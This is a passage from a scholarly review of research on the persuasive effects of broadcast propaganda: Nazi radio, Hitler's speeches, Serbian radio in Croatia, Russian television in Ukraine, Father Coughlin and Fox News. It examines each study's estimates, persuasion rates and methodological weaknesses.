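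The placebo tests were reassuring. Signal strength had no significant relation to any party's vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. Of 120 tests on elections between 1920 and 1928, ten were significant at the 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about twelve. The effect on the Nazi vote still changed direction when the researchers held signal strength at its 1928 level, so new transmitters cannot explain the reversal.

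### Votes before and after the takeover

Radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote in 1930 and added to it in 1933:

| | September 1930 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Slant of political broadcasts | Against the Nazis | For the Nazis |
| Effect of 8.2 points more predicted subscribers on the change in the Nazi vote (points) | −1.8 | +1.0 |
| Actual Nazi vote (%) | 18.2 | 43.9 |
| Estimated Nazi vote without radio (%) | 22.3 | 41.0 |
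| Persuasion rate (%) | 36.8 | 9.8 |

The 8.2 points in the second row are one standard deviation of actual subscription rates. The 1930 estimate is the better supported of the two. Its standard error implies that radio reduced the Nazi vote share by between 1.5 and 6.7 points, and other results from the same period are consistent with it. The Nazi vote fell in districts whose reception improved between 1930 and 1932, relative to other districts. Support for the 1929 referendum was also about 11 percent lower where predicted subscriptions were one standard deviation higher. The four estimates for the 1932 presidential election have the expected signs, but only one is statistically significant.

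The figure for March 1933 is less certain. The same calculation gives a range of about zero to 6 points for radio's contribution. The central estimate of 2.9 points is about a quarter of what the Nazis gained between November 1932 and March 1933. An earlier draft, *Radio and the Rise of Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2013), put it at 5 points.

It isn't clear that Nazi propaganda produced this gain. The takeover put Nazi propaganda on the air and also took the Nazis' opponents off it, and a comparison with November 1932 combines the two effects. In the draft, signal strength no longer predicted the Nazi vote in March 1933 when the estimate didn't adjust for the previous election. Five weeks of Nazi control had therefore raised the Nazi vote in districts with good reception back to the level elsewhere, but no higher. Some of the gain may have come from silencing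 the Nazis' opponents.

The persuasion rate for the government's fairly mild campaign in 1930 is nearly four times the rate for Hitler's in 1933, partly because the two rates measure different acts. A listener could follow the government's advice by voting for any moderate party or by staying at home, whereas the Nazi message worked only if the listener voted Nazi. Adena and colleagues note that an independent Russian television channel achieved a rate of 65 percent in 1999 with a negative message like the one in 1930. The Nazis also had only five weeks, and they aimed their campaign at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Both German rates depend on the assumption that four voters listened on each subscription, and both have the problems that Jun and Lee found in the usual formula.

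By March 1933 the Nazis were also using force. A February decree had suspended most civil liberties, and the police had arrested the Communist leaders. If this terror was worse in districts with good radio reception, the study would wrongly attribute some of the terror's effect to radio, although the controls for city status and population should limit this error.

### Joining the party

The Nazi party stopped accepting new members in May 1933 because so many people had applied. Using a sample of membership cards covering 613 districts, Adena and colleagues found that more people joined between February and May in districts with better radio reception. They found no significant relation for 1932.

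They attribute 58 percent of these new members to radio, but their coefficients imply a smaller share. At the average predicted subscription rate, enrolment was about 58 percent higher than it would have been without radio, so radio would account for 58 of every 158 new members, or 37 percent. That is still far more than its effect on votes. People on the verge of joining may have been easier to influence than the average voter, and joining a ruling party brings advantages that joining an opposition party does not. Broadcasts could have recruited listeners by convincing them that the new government would last, without changing their political views.

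### Denunciations, letters and attacks

Incidents of harassment and violence against Jews followed the same pattern as votes, though less clearly. Between 1929 and 1932, such incidents were slightly rarer in cities with better reception, but the difference could be due to chance. In 1933 and 1934, they were more common in those cities, and a signal ten decibels stronger raised the chance of a recorded incident in a given year by 2.4 percentage points. When each year is analyzed separately, only the results for 1930 and 1933 are statistically significant.

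The study uses three measures of what Germans did in the later 1930s. The first is the number of antisemitic letters that readers in each city sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. The second is the number of Jews deported from the city before 1942. Adena and colleagues treat these early deportations as a sign of local hostility, because most cases against Jews by the Gestapo, the secret police, began with a denunciation by a local person. The third is whether attackers damaged or destroyed the synagogue in the pogrom of November 1938.

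A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. The average city had only 11.7 deportations and 1.76 letters, so the effect on letters is about one extra letter for every three cities. Attacks on synagogues were significantly related to reception in the 2013 draft but not in the 2015 version. Party officials organised those attacks, which would leave less room for a broadcast to influence ordinary people.

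The evidence for these results is weaker than the evidence for the election results. The Nazis controlled radio throughout this period, so Adena and colleagues could not use a change in control and could only compare cities with strong and weak signals. They did check that signal strength was unrelated to crime before 1920 and to anti-Jewish pogroms in the 1920s. Deportations are also an indirect measure, since they depended on how many Jews still lived in the city and how zealous its officials were.

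The letters also do not isolate the effect of antisemitic broadcasts. These were prominent in September 1935, when the regime announced a new racial law, but then became rare until late 1938. Much of the increase in letters may have come from Nazi radio in general.

### Old hatreds

No survey recorded what Germans thought of Jews before 1933, so Adena and colleagues used an older sign of antisemitism: whether a town had massacred its Jews during the Black Death, in 1348–1350. The test covers only the roughly 300 cities that had a Jewish community at the time, because elsewhere the absence of a massacre is not evidence of tolerance. Voigtländer and Voth report in *Hatred transformed* that towns with medieval pogroms were also more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s.

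The effect of radio differed sharply between the two groups of towns:

| Effect of a signal one standard deviation stronger | Deportations | Letters to *Der Stürmer* |
|---|---|---|
| All cities | +21% | +22% |
| Cities with a medieval pogrom (approximate) | +14% | +17% |
| Cities with a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom | −28% | −45% |

The figures for pogrom towns are the sum of two coefficients that Adena and colleagues report separately. They describe the effect in these towns as 2.6 to 3.8 times the average, but that ratio uses the difference in effect between towns with and without a pogrom, not the effect in pogrom towns. The effect in pogrom towns was no larger than the average for all cities, and they report no standard error for it, so it may not differ from zero. The difference between the two groups is highly significant for both outcomes. The backlash in towns without a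 pogrom is highly significant for letters but only marginally significant for deportations.

Two other measures cover nearly all the cities. The first is the 1924 vote for the National Socialist Freedom Party, a far-right antisemitic list that stood in for the banned Nazi party. Where its vote was one standard deviation above average, radio had about twice the usual effect on deportations and 1.8 times the usual effect on letters. Radio typically had no effect in the quarter of cities where the party did worst. The second is inequality in landholding in 1895, which Adena and colleagues use as a sign of economic anxiety, though the link is speculative. Where inequality was one standard deviation above average, radio had about twice the usual effect on letters and deportations.

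Neither of these measures reproduces the backlash in letters or deportations. At a far-right vote of zero, the estimated effect of radio is close to zero and slightly positive. Adena and colleagues reasonably reply that a town could be antisemitic without voting for that party. At the lowest levels of land inequality, the estimated effect is negative only for attacks on synagogues. We therefore have good evidence that Nazi radio worked better where antisemitism was already strong, as social media later did in studies of hate crime in Russia and Germany. The evidence that the broadcasts made tolerant towns more resistant is much weaker, because it depends mainly on one medieval variable that may also reflect other lasting differences between towns.

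### Permission or belief

As in Rwanda, the broadcasts may have made people feel permitted to act on hatred they already had. Or they may have made listeners believe worse things about Jews, especially listeners who already half believed them.

Adena and colleagues argue that permission cannot be the whole explanation, because news that an act will go unpunished might not affect people who don't want to commit it, but should not make them less likely to do so. They think listeners in tolerant towns recognised the claims about Jews as false and concluded that the regime was dishonest and dangerous. These listeners would have been less willing to cooperate with it, and some may have hidden Jews.

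This argument is sound if the backlash was real, but it applies only to tolerant towns. Even if listeners there judged the broadcasts by their content, the increase in antisemitic towns could still be due entirely to permission. Deportations may also have fallen because the broadcasts frightened Jews into emigrating while they still could, though that would not explain the fall in letters. To separate permission from belief, researchers would need to know what individual listeners thought before and after the broadcasts, and the German records show only what people did.

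### Hitler's campaign speeches

The Nazis won more than a third of the vote in July 1932 despite radio broadcasts against them. Many contemporaries credited Hitler's oratory, and several German states had banned him from speaking in public in the 1920s. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested whether his speeches won votes, using records of 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

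Hitler preferred to speak in populous places and, once he began to travel by plane in April 1932, tended to speak near airfields. To account for this, Selb and Munzert estimated how likely each county was to receive a visit, then paired counties within ten kilometres of a speech with unvisited counties that had been about equally likely to get one. They left out places just beyond the ten kilometres because people there might have travelled to hear him. They then compared how the Nazi vote in each pair changed from one election to the next.

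Most of the visits' estimated effects were smaller than one percent of eligible voters, and few were statistically significant. In the election of July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, their vote rose less in visited counties than in the matched counties. In 1930 the visits reduced turnout by 2.4 percentage points and seemed to hurt the Communists, perhaps because Nazi violence around the rallies kept opponents at home.

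Hitler's campaign visits clearly helped him only in the second round of the 1932 presidential election. Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and spoke 21 times. The visits raised Hitler's vote share by about 1.2 percentage points in the areas he visited, but he lost the election by 16 points.

The study measures what a visit added to the party's other campaigning, such as posters, local speakers and street marches. It would miss any effect that Hitler's fame had on the whole country. The estimate for 1930 is also too imprecise to rule out a gain of two or three points, as large as the effects Adena and colleagues found for radio. The margins of error are narrower for the later elections. The results make it unlikely that Hitler's presence in a town won over many people who would not otherwise have voted for him.

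According to Adena and colleagues' 2013 draft, Nazi radio had a larger effect in March 1933 where Hitler had spoken in earlier years. The speeches may have prepared audiences for the broadcasts, or Hitler may have chosen to speak in places that were already more receptive. The 2015 version uses his speeches only as a control variable.

### Children under the regime

Voting studies cover adults who vote within weeks or months of a campaign. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for effects half a century later in people who had been children under Hitler. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 with 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They classed anyone who gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews had too much influence in the world, as a committed antisemite.

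About 4 percent of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s. With controls for education and other characteristics, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher among the 1930s generation than among everyone else, and 3.9 points higher than among other people born before 1950. The second comparison is better because older Germans tend to be more antisemitic, and it partly accounts for this. Those born in the 1920s also held more negative views on average, but the men among them were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical of these men had volunteered for units with very high losses and died in the war.

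Prior attitudes mattered here too. The study measures them by the vote for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Where that vote was ten points higher, the share of committed antisemites was 4.4 points higher in the 1930s generation, but only 0.4 points higher in other generations. Unlike the tolerant towns in the radio study, places with no such vote showed no backlash. The share of committed antisemites there was still about 4 points higher in the 1930s generation than in others. Children had less experience than adults to contradict what they were told, and they had to attend school, whereas listeners could turn off the radio.

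Local differences in radio subscriptions, cinema seats and party membership did not predict how antisemitic this generation became. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and the Hitler Youth, the party's compulsory youth organisation, were probably the main influences. They infer this by elimination, because school and the Hitler Youth were the same everywhere and their effects could not be tested by comparing regions. The 1930s generation also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children, and comparing birth years cannot separate the effects of these experiences from those of schooling. Many respondents had presumably moved since childhood, which would make any effect of local radio harder to detect. The finding does not contradict Adena and colleagues, who studied what people did in the 1930s, not what their children believed in the 1990s.

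### Monopoly and force

The Weimar government also controlled the radio and kept the Nazis almost completely off the air. The Nazi vote still rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932. Control of radio slowed the party but didn't stop it, because Germans could still read Nazi papers, attend Nazi rallies and see the economy collapsing.

The Nazis took power in January 1933 and by the summer had banned the other parties and closed the independent newspapers. They dismissed radio employees they considered unreliable and prosecuted people who listened to foreign stations. Party wardens set up communal receivers, organised group listening and reported anyone who tuned in to those stations. Germans who doubted what they heard on the radio had few ways to check it and good reason to keep quiet.

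The Nazi state also backed words with force. A denunciation led to deportation only if the police acted on it. As in Rwanda, listeners could infer from official broadcasts what would happen to people who attacked or protected the minority.

Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda took full effect only once the party had begun to control the state, social organisations and the mass media. The order of events fits this view, but no German study tests it directly. The takeover of the radio, the arrests and the closure of newspapers came within months of each other and affected the whole country, as the civil war did in Rwanda, so the estimates for 1933 and later cannot show what the same broadcasts would have done where opponents could still reply.

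## Hostile broadcasts across the border in Croatia and Ukraine

RTLM and Nazi radio addressed people the broadcasters wanted on their side. Broadcasts also cross borders and reach people with good reason to dislike the broadcaster. Studies of Serbian radio in Croatia and Russian television in Ukraine found that such broadcasts can change votes, sometimes against the broadcaster's interests.

### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

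Croatia fought for independence from Yugoslavia between 1991 and 1995 against its Serb minority, which had military support from Serbia. The war caused about 20,000 casualties, most of them civilians, and Serb forces occupied much of the border region until the war ended. More than a decade later, people in some villages there could still pick up RTS, the Serbian public broadcaster, which had supported the wartime regime. Its radio stations were officially required to strengthen Serbian national identity. They devoted 9 percent of their coverage to neighbouring countries, mainly to war and war crimes, and many observers considered their news biased in Serbia's favour.

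DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011; journal version 2014), in *Cross-border media and nationalism*, studied how these broadcasts affected Croatian politics. RTS made its programmes for Serbs, and if it had wanted Croatian listeners it would probably have put its transmitters closer to the border. But Croats could follow them easily, because spoken Serbian and Croatian differ about as much as British and American English. Many seem to have tuned in for the music, including songs by Yugoslav-era singers, which Croatia restricted in public places.

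Interviewers questioned 70 people on the main streets of nine villages. In villages with RTS reception, 74 percent of respondents listened to Serbian radio at least sometimes, compared with 38 percent in the others. Backlash is hard to study because people usually avoid broadcasters they dislike, but here Croats who listened for the music also heard politics they would not have sought out.

The researchers took a portable radio to 139 villages and found a listenable RTS signal in the centre of only 16. They also used the Irregular Terrain Model to predict signal strength in all 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. Reception on the portable radio reflected obstacles that the model omits, such as forests. Of 15 social and wartime characteristics, only the share of people with higher education was clearly related to reception on the portable radio.

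### More votes for extreme nationalists

In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme nationalist parties did better in villages with reception:

| Parties | Average vote (%) | Effect of RTS reception (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme nationalists | 7.0 | +2.6 | 0.8 |
| Moderate nationalists | 36.2 | −4.1 | 2.4 |
| Social Democrats | 25.1 | +0.9 | 1.5 |

The main extreme party wanted a Croatia for Croats only, with territory taken from its neighbours. The Social Democrats were the large party least hostile to Serbia. Only the result for the extreme parties is clear in these figures. But when DellaVigna and colleagues used predicted signal strength instead, all three effects had the same signs and were statistically significant. They detected no change in turnout.

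The broadcasts also seem to have increased graffiti offensive to Serbs, such as "Kill a Serb", which the researchers found on public buildings in 36 of the 139 villages. Reception raised the probability of finding such graffiti by about 36 percentage points, which amounts to about six more villages among the 16 that received the signal.

To convert the effect on votes into a persuasion rate, the researchers adjusted for turnout, which was 56 percent. An increase of 2.6 points among voters is about 1.5 points among everyone entitled to vote. Reception raised the share of people who listened by 31 points, and about 95 percent of people would not have voted for the extreme parties without the broadcasts. Dividing 1.5 by 0.31 and then by 0.95 gives a persuasion rate of about 5 percent. The estimate based on signal strength is about 3 percent. The listening figure comes from only 70 people, so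 its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 55 points. That range alone allows a persuasion rate of anywhere from 3 to 20 percent.

The study's weakest point is its treatment of distance from the transmitter. Unlike Olken's analysis, the main Croatian estimates do not control for the "free-space" signal. When DellaVigna and colleagues added this control, the effect of reception fell from 2.6 points to 0.8, with a standard error of 1.0. The estimate based on signal strength fell by about a third but remained significant. Some of the apparent effect may therefore be due to where the transmitters stood.

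A placebo test used Hungarian radio, which also crosses the border but few Croats understand. Its reception had no measurable effect, although the standard error was too large to rule out an effect as big as that of RTS. A more precise test using signal strength also showed no measurable effect. Villagers with RTS reception listened to Croatian stations less often, which could account for part of the RTS effect, but controlling for the strength of Croatian signals made little difference.

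The effect reappeared in the 2011 election, at 2.4 points, even though parties had avoided nationalist themes in that campaign because Croatia was about to join the European Union. The same villages showed no effect in 2003. Engineers were then still repairing transmitters and many refugees had not returned home, so reception measured in 2009 and 2010 was a poor measure of what voters had heard in 2003.

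### Fifteen minutes in a classroom

Villages with an RTS signal may have differed from the others in ways that also affected hostility to Serbs, so comparing them could not establish whether hearing RTS made people more hostile. An earlier draft, *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012), describes a December 2010 experiment that addressed this problem. Eighty Croatian students at the University of Vukovar, in a city Serb forces had occupied, each listened to about 15 minutes of news and music. All heard the same two Croatian news items. The researchers then randomly assigned them to hear two songs and a third news item from a Croatian station, from RTS or from B92, a private Serbian station more neutral towards Croats. None of the news was about the war in Croatia, but one of the RTS songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war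 crimes there.

Students who heard either Serbian station expressed colder feelings towards Serbs than those who heard only Croatian radio, and were less willing to work with one. Their attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. RTS had a larger effect than B92 on both questions, which suggests that RTS's nationalism mattered as well as the reminder that Serbia was next door. But the two stations had similar effects on two of the three questions about Serbs as classmates, friends or spouses for the students' children.

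The experiment supports the claim that the broadcasts provoked hostility, but it measured attitudes only minutes after the students listened, and they may have guessed what the researchers expected. Its results also only partly match the election results. RTS made the students rank the moderate nationalists higher and the Social Democrats lower, the reverse of the pattern in the villages. The extreme party rose slightly in their rankings, but the change could be due to chance. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that the young, educated students had different political preferences from the villagers.

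### Why this counts as backlash

RTS probably did not intend to influence Croats, so its broadcasts did not backfire in the strict sense. The result still counts as backlash because listeners moved away from the side the broadcasts favoured. Programmes meant to build pride among Serbs made Croats, who had recently fought Serbs, more nationalistic.

Croats could have reacted this way without weighing the station's arguments and rejecting them. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that the broadcasts may have reminded Croats of the war or made a new one seem more likely. Croats may also have worried about how the radio affected Serbs still living in Croatia. In each case, they would have treated the broadcasts as evidence about Serbia's attitude, so better arguments for the Serbian view of the war might have alarmed them more.

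The effect tended to be smaller in villages that had more war-disabled residents or had played an important role in the fighting. DellaVigna and colleagues explain that memories of the war were already vivid there, so the radio added less to them. The extreme parties won only about 7 percent of the vote in the average village, so a shortage of voters left to convert can't explain the smaller effect.

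### Russian television in Ukraine

Unlike the Croatian villages, which had no large audience sympathetic to Serbia, eastern Ukraine had many people sympathetic to Russia. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied Ukraine's presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014. By then, the country's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, had fled, Russia had annexed Crimea, and a Russian-backed separatist war was developing in the east. Russian television promoted the Russian view of these events.

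Russian television's analogue signal crossed the border into Ukraine, but because of the terrain, some settlements received it well while neighbouring ones did not receive it at all. Peisakhin and Rozenas compared election returns from precincts, the small areas around polling stations, and combined them with a survey of people's viewing, attitudes and votes.

Both sources showed that access to Russian television raised average support for pro-Russian parties and candidates. In their abstract, Peisakhin and Rozenas call the increase substantial but give no figure. They attribute it to persuasion rather than mobilisation. Mobilisation would have brought more pro-Russian voters to the polls without changing anyone's views, but the survey showed that attitudes had changed too.

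The average effect combined very different reactions. The broadcasts were more likely to sway people towards the pro-Russian side if they already sympathised with Russia or lived in places that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. People who already disliked Russia either did not respond or moved further away from that side. The overall effect favoured Russia's preferred candidates because the area studied had long leaned towards them. In *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire?*, a newspaper article about the study, Peisakhin and Rozenas conclude that the broadcasts pushed people on both sides towards the extremes.

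Russian broadcasts had reached eastern Ukraine for years before 2014. If they had influenced earlier elections, some of the voters classed as already sympathetic to Russia had become so by watching Russian television. The study would still show that the 2014 broadcasts affected the two groups differently.

### How a small average can hide polarisation

Suppose a district has 1,000 voters. Half sympathise with a foreign government, half oppose it, and everyone watches its television channel. The broadcasts change the vote for a party friendly to that government as follows:

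| | Without the broadcasts | With the broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from 500 sympathisers | 300 (60%) | 350 (70%) |
| Votes from 500 opponents | 100 (20%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total for the party | 400 (40%) | 405 (40.5%) |
| Gap between the groups (points) | 40 | 59 |

The broadcasts win over 50 of the 200 sympathisers who would not otherwise have voted for the party, or 25 percent, and drive away 45 of its 100 supporters among the opponents. At least 95 people change their votes, and the gap between the groups grows by almost half. But the party's vote rises by only half a point, which most studies could not distinguish from zero. The usual formula divides that half point by the 60 percent who would not have voted for the party, which gives a persuasion rate of 0.8 percent.

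The average also depends on who lives in the district. Let s be the share of sympathisers. The effect on the party's vote, in points, is then:

10s − 9(1 − s)

The party gains 4.3 points if 70 percent are sympathisers but loses 3.3 if only 30 percent are, even though each group reacts the same way in both cases. The positive average in eastern Ukraine is therefore a poor guide to the effect Russian television would have in a region that mostly opposed Russia.

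An average effect near zero can hide polarisation, but it can also mean that everybody ignored the broadcasts. Researchers can tell which happened only if they know what people thought beforehand.

### When a hostile source persuades

The most obvious difference between the Ukrainians whom Russian television persuaded and those it did not is how much they trusted the sender. openDemocracy reported a survey in which only 30 percent of Ukrainian adults outside Crimea trusted Russia's main channel at least somewhat. The figure was 66 percent among ethnic Russians and 62 percent in the three eastern regions. Some viewers could therefore take a claim as news while others dismissed it as enemy propaganda. But trust and political sympathy are correlated, so it is impossible to tell from the Ukrainian results which mattered more.

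First-hand knowledge may limit how much even a trusted source can persuade people. Chapman and Gerber (2019) surveyed people in Kyrgyzstan, where many watch Russian television. Frequent viewers tended to have a lower opinion of the United States and to hold the West responsible for the fighting in Ukraine. But they rated how well Russia protects its own residents no differently from less frequent viewers, probably because many Kyrgyz citizens have worked in Russia or know somebody who has. These are only associations, and people who already distrusted the West may have chosen to watch Russian channels.

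The German evidence also suggests that prior attitudes matter, since Nazi radio seems to have reduced antisemitic acts in towns with little history of antisemitism. In the Croatian villages, however, RTS had less effect where memories of the war were strongest. Strong feelings can therefore make people react more to a message, or react less because it adds little to what they already feel.

Government efforts to counter foreign propaganda may not work. In an interview with Hromadske, *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People* (2015), Peisakhin recommended objective reporting and warned that partisan replies might push pro-Russian viewers further from the Ukrainian government. His advice is a plausible extension of his findings, but he had studied Russian broadcasts, not Ukrainian replies. Ukraine also banned four Russian channels in the Donbas, the region where the rebellion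 had begun, on 25 March 2014, according to *A Contextual Model Of The Secessionist Rebellion in Eastern Ukraine* (2016). In April, rebels captured the state television offices in Donetsk, cut off Ukrainian broadcasts and put Russian channels back on air.

Peisakhin and Rozenas propose that a foreign sender's choice of audience can reveal what it wants. They argue that if Russia targeted likely Trump voters in the 2016 American election, that would suggest an attempt to elect him, while spreading messages widely would suggest an attempt to divide the country. The same test could apply to foreign influence operations that use AI, but it works only if the sender understands how audiences react. Inferring intent from results is risky, because in Croatia RTS apparently polarised voters it was not addressing.

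### From villages to voters

Village results show how many votes each party received but not which voters switched parties. DellaVigna and colleagues think some moderate nationalists in Croatia switched to the extreme nationalist parties while other voters moved towards the Social Democrats. The totals fit that account, but they would also fit one in which moderate nationalists moved to the Social Democrats and the extreme parties gained votes from people who had previously backed small parties or stayed at home.

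The region also had Serb residents, who favoured the Social Democrats over any other party. If Serbs and Croats reacted differently to the same station, village totals could show polarisation even if opinion among Croats had moved in only one direction. Graffiti are an even weaker measure of how many people changed their minds, because one person can paint a slogan that the rest of the village dislikes.

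Precinct returns in Ukraine have the same limitation. A larger pro-Russian vote in a precinct that had always leaned towards Russia might come from its pro-Western minority. The survey found the same split among individuals, which makes this less likely, but people may misreport their earlier votes to match their current views.

Data on individuals can reveal differences that an average hides. In a survey about Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, respondents reported how they voted and whether they watched NTV, a television station critical of Vladimir Putin. Jun and Lee used the survey to estimate an average persuasion rate of 75 percent against voting for Unity, the pro-government party, but only 21 percent in favour of voting for OVR, the most popular opposition party. The people most inclined to watch NTV were the easiest to dissuade from voting for Unity and the hardest to persuade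 to vote for OVR.

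## Father Coughlin, Fox News and campaign advertising in the United States

Nazi radio and RTLM had few domestic rivals once their backers held power. American broadcasters have always had competitors, yet economists attribute large effects on votes to two one-sided broadcasters, the priest Charles Coughlin in the 1930s and the cable channel Fox News from 2000. By contrast, average effects were close to zero in more than a hundred randomised experiments on ordinary campaigning.

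### The radio priest

Coughlin began broadcasting sermons from a parish near Detroit in 1926 and turned to politics when the Great Depression began. The CBS network dropped him in 1931 because he would not tone down his attacks on bankers, so he bought airtime from individual stations. In a 1938 poll, 27.5 percent of Americans said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election.

Coughlin first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, then turned on him when the administration ignored his economic proposals. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) classified every mention of Roosevelt in the surviving transcripts of Coughlin's broadcasts. About 66 percent were positive and none negative in 1933, but almost 80 percent were negative and none positive in 1936. That year Coughlin helped found the Union Party, which ran William Lemke for president.

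Wang used the reception design to estimate the effect of the 1936 broadcasts on Roosevelt's vote. The analysis covers 1,978 counties and excludes the South, because Coughlin had no stations there. It compares counties within the same state, holding constant the free-space signal and each county's terrain, social make-up and earlier votes. Of the 33 stations that carried Coughlin in 1936, 25 had already carried him in 1933, so he had not picked most of them to hurt Roosevelt.

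Increasing the strength of Coughlin's radio signal by one standard deviation reduced Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.6). The Republican candidate gained about 2.0 of those points. Other parties, mainly Coughlin's own, gained 0.4, which could be due to chance. As with NTV in Russia, it was easier to turn people against a candidate than to win votes for a particular alternative.

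The result holds up in most checks. Reception in 1936 was not significantly related to votes between 1920 and 1932, and signals from network stations that did not carry Coughlin had no measurable effect. Roosevelt also lost more ground between 1932 and 1936 where reception was better. But the effect shrank to between 1.0 and 2.1 points when Wang compared neighbouring counties with almost the same free-space signal. When the South was included, the effect was 1.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

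### How many listeners did he persuade?

A signal one standard deviation stronger raised the share of regular listeners by 12.1 percentage points and lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 points. Wang estimates that Roosevelt would have won 70.7 percent of the vote without the broadcasts. Dividing 2.4 by 12.1 and then by 0.707 gives a persuasion rate of 28.1 percent. The standard error is 8.9 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 46 percent.

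The figure of 70.7 percent is hard to believe because it means Coughlin lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 12 points. About 30 percent of people outside the South listened regularly, so if Coughlin dissuaded 28 percent of the Roosevelt voters among them, Roosevelt lost only about 6 points. The 12-point estimate comes from extending a straight line to the weakest signal in the data, about five standard deviations away. The persuasion rate hardly depends on this estimate, and would be about 31 percent with a 6-point loss.

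The listening data are a bigger problem. People were recalling their habits a year and a half after the election, and the data give their location only by state. The data also count only regular listeners, so the true rate is lower if Coughlin influenced people who listened occasionally.

The estimated effects outlasted the broadcasts. In late 1939 the broadcasters' association barred controversial subjects from sponsored programmes, and Coughlin was off the air by the following spring. A signal one standard deviation stronger in 1936 was associated with a loss of 3.0 points for Roosevelt in 1940 and 3.4 points in 1944. The effect on the Democratic vote shrank after Roosevelt's death and had vanished by 1972. Wang takes this as evidence that the broadcasts changed how people saw the Democrats. But the estimated effect on Roosevelt's vote grew after the broadcasts stopped, which could also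 have happened if these counties were leaving him for some other reason.

### Nazi sympathisers and war bonds

By 1938 Coughlin was openly antisemitic. He described the November pogrom in Germany as a defence against communism and supported the German-American Bund, the leading pro-Nazi organisation in the United States. According to FBI records, 54 cities had a Bund branch in 1940. Wang found that a city was about 10 percentage points more likely to have a branch if Coughlin's 1939 signal there was one standard deviation stronger. This is a large difference, since only about 7 percent of the cities studied had a branch.

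The timing supports a link with what Coughlin said, because reception had no significant relation to the presence of the Friends of New Germany, an earlier pro-Nazi group, in 1934, before he turned to open antisemitism. A few dozen enthusiasts can run a branch, so the result is weak evidence of how many ordinary listeners came to dislike Jews. It suggests that the broadcasts helped to organise people at the extreme, much as RTLM seems to have worked through a small number of militants.

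Americans in places with better reception also bought fewer war bonds, which the government sold to pay for the Second World War. Sales per person in 1944 were about 16 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of signal strength. This fits Coughlin's opposition to American entry into the war. But the comparison is weaker than the one for votes, because Wang had no data on bond sales from before the broadcasts, and Coughlin had been off the air for four years by 1944.

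### Catholics, readers and radio owners

In the quarter of counties with the most Catholics, a stronger signal reduced Roosevelt's vote share by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 elsewhere. Other parties gained about 1.5 points in those counties and almost nothing in the rest, so Coughlin's own party probably did best among Catholics. Wang estimates a persuasion rate of 38 percent in heavily Catholic counties. A stronger signal did not increase listening more in Catholic states than in others, which suggests that listeners in Catholic areas were easier to persuade, although nobody recorded the religion of individual voters.

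The effect was also larger where more families owned radios, as we would expect if the broadcasts caused it. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang said the effect was smaller in counties where more people were literate. Yanagizawa-Drott found the same pattern in Rwanda and attributed it to access to other news.

Coughlin's listeners may have followed other news less. In a 1939 poll, people in states with a stronger signal were about 30 percentage points less likely to listen regularly to news broadcasts and 15 points less likely to read a daily newspaper regularly. Coughlin alone cannot explain the 30-point gap, because the same increase in signal had raised his regular audience by only 12 points in 1936. Other differences between states probably account for much of it.

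### Fox News reaches some towns first

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies carried it in about a fifth of the towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan studied in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). Cable systems had limited room for channels, and the companies signed with Fox at different times. AT&T Broadband, which had taken over a company that signed early, offered the channel in 32.5 percent of its towns, compared with 7.5 percent for Adelphia, which signed late.

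DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, some with Fox News and some without. They controlled for demographics and the size of each cable system. Republicans gained 0.4 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it in the same congressional district, and 0.7 points more when the comparison was within the same county. That amounts to about 200,000 votes nationwide, which is a small number unless an election is as close as the one in 2000.

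Towns that got the channel later, by 2003, had shown no unusual shift in 2000, and the towns with Fox News in 2000 had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed. It is therefore unlikely that Fox just arrived first in places that were already turning conservative. But an earlier draft of the paper had found no effect, which makes independent confirmation valuable. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found an effect of roughly the same size for 2000 in a new dataset.

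The persuasion rate is much less certain than the number of votes, because it depends on who counts as a viewer:

| Who counts as a viewer | Rate comparing towns within districts (%) | Rate comparing towns within counties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who recalled watching in the past week | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| Anyone whose diary showed at least one full half-hour | 11.6 | 28.3 |

The figure of 11.6 percent in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review is only one of these four. DellaVigna and Kaplan later recalculated the rate as 4 to 8 percent in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*. Wang lists Martin and Yurukoglu's rates as 58 percent for 2000 and 27 to 28 percent for 2004 and 2008. The two teams roughly agree on the votes gained in 2000, so they probably differ mainly over how many additional people watched.

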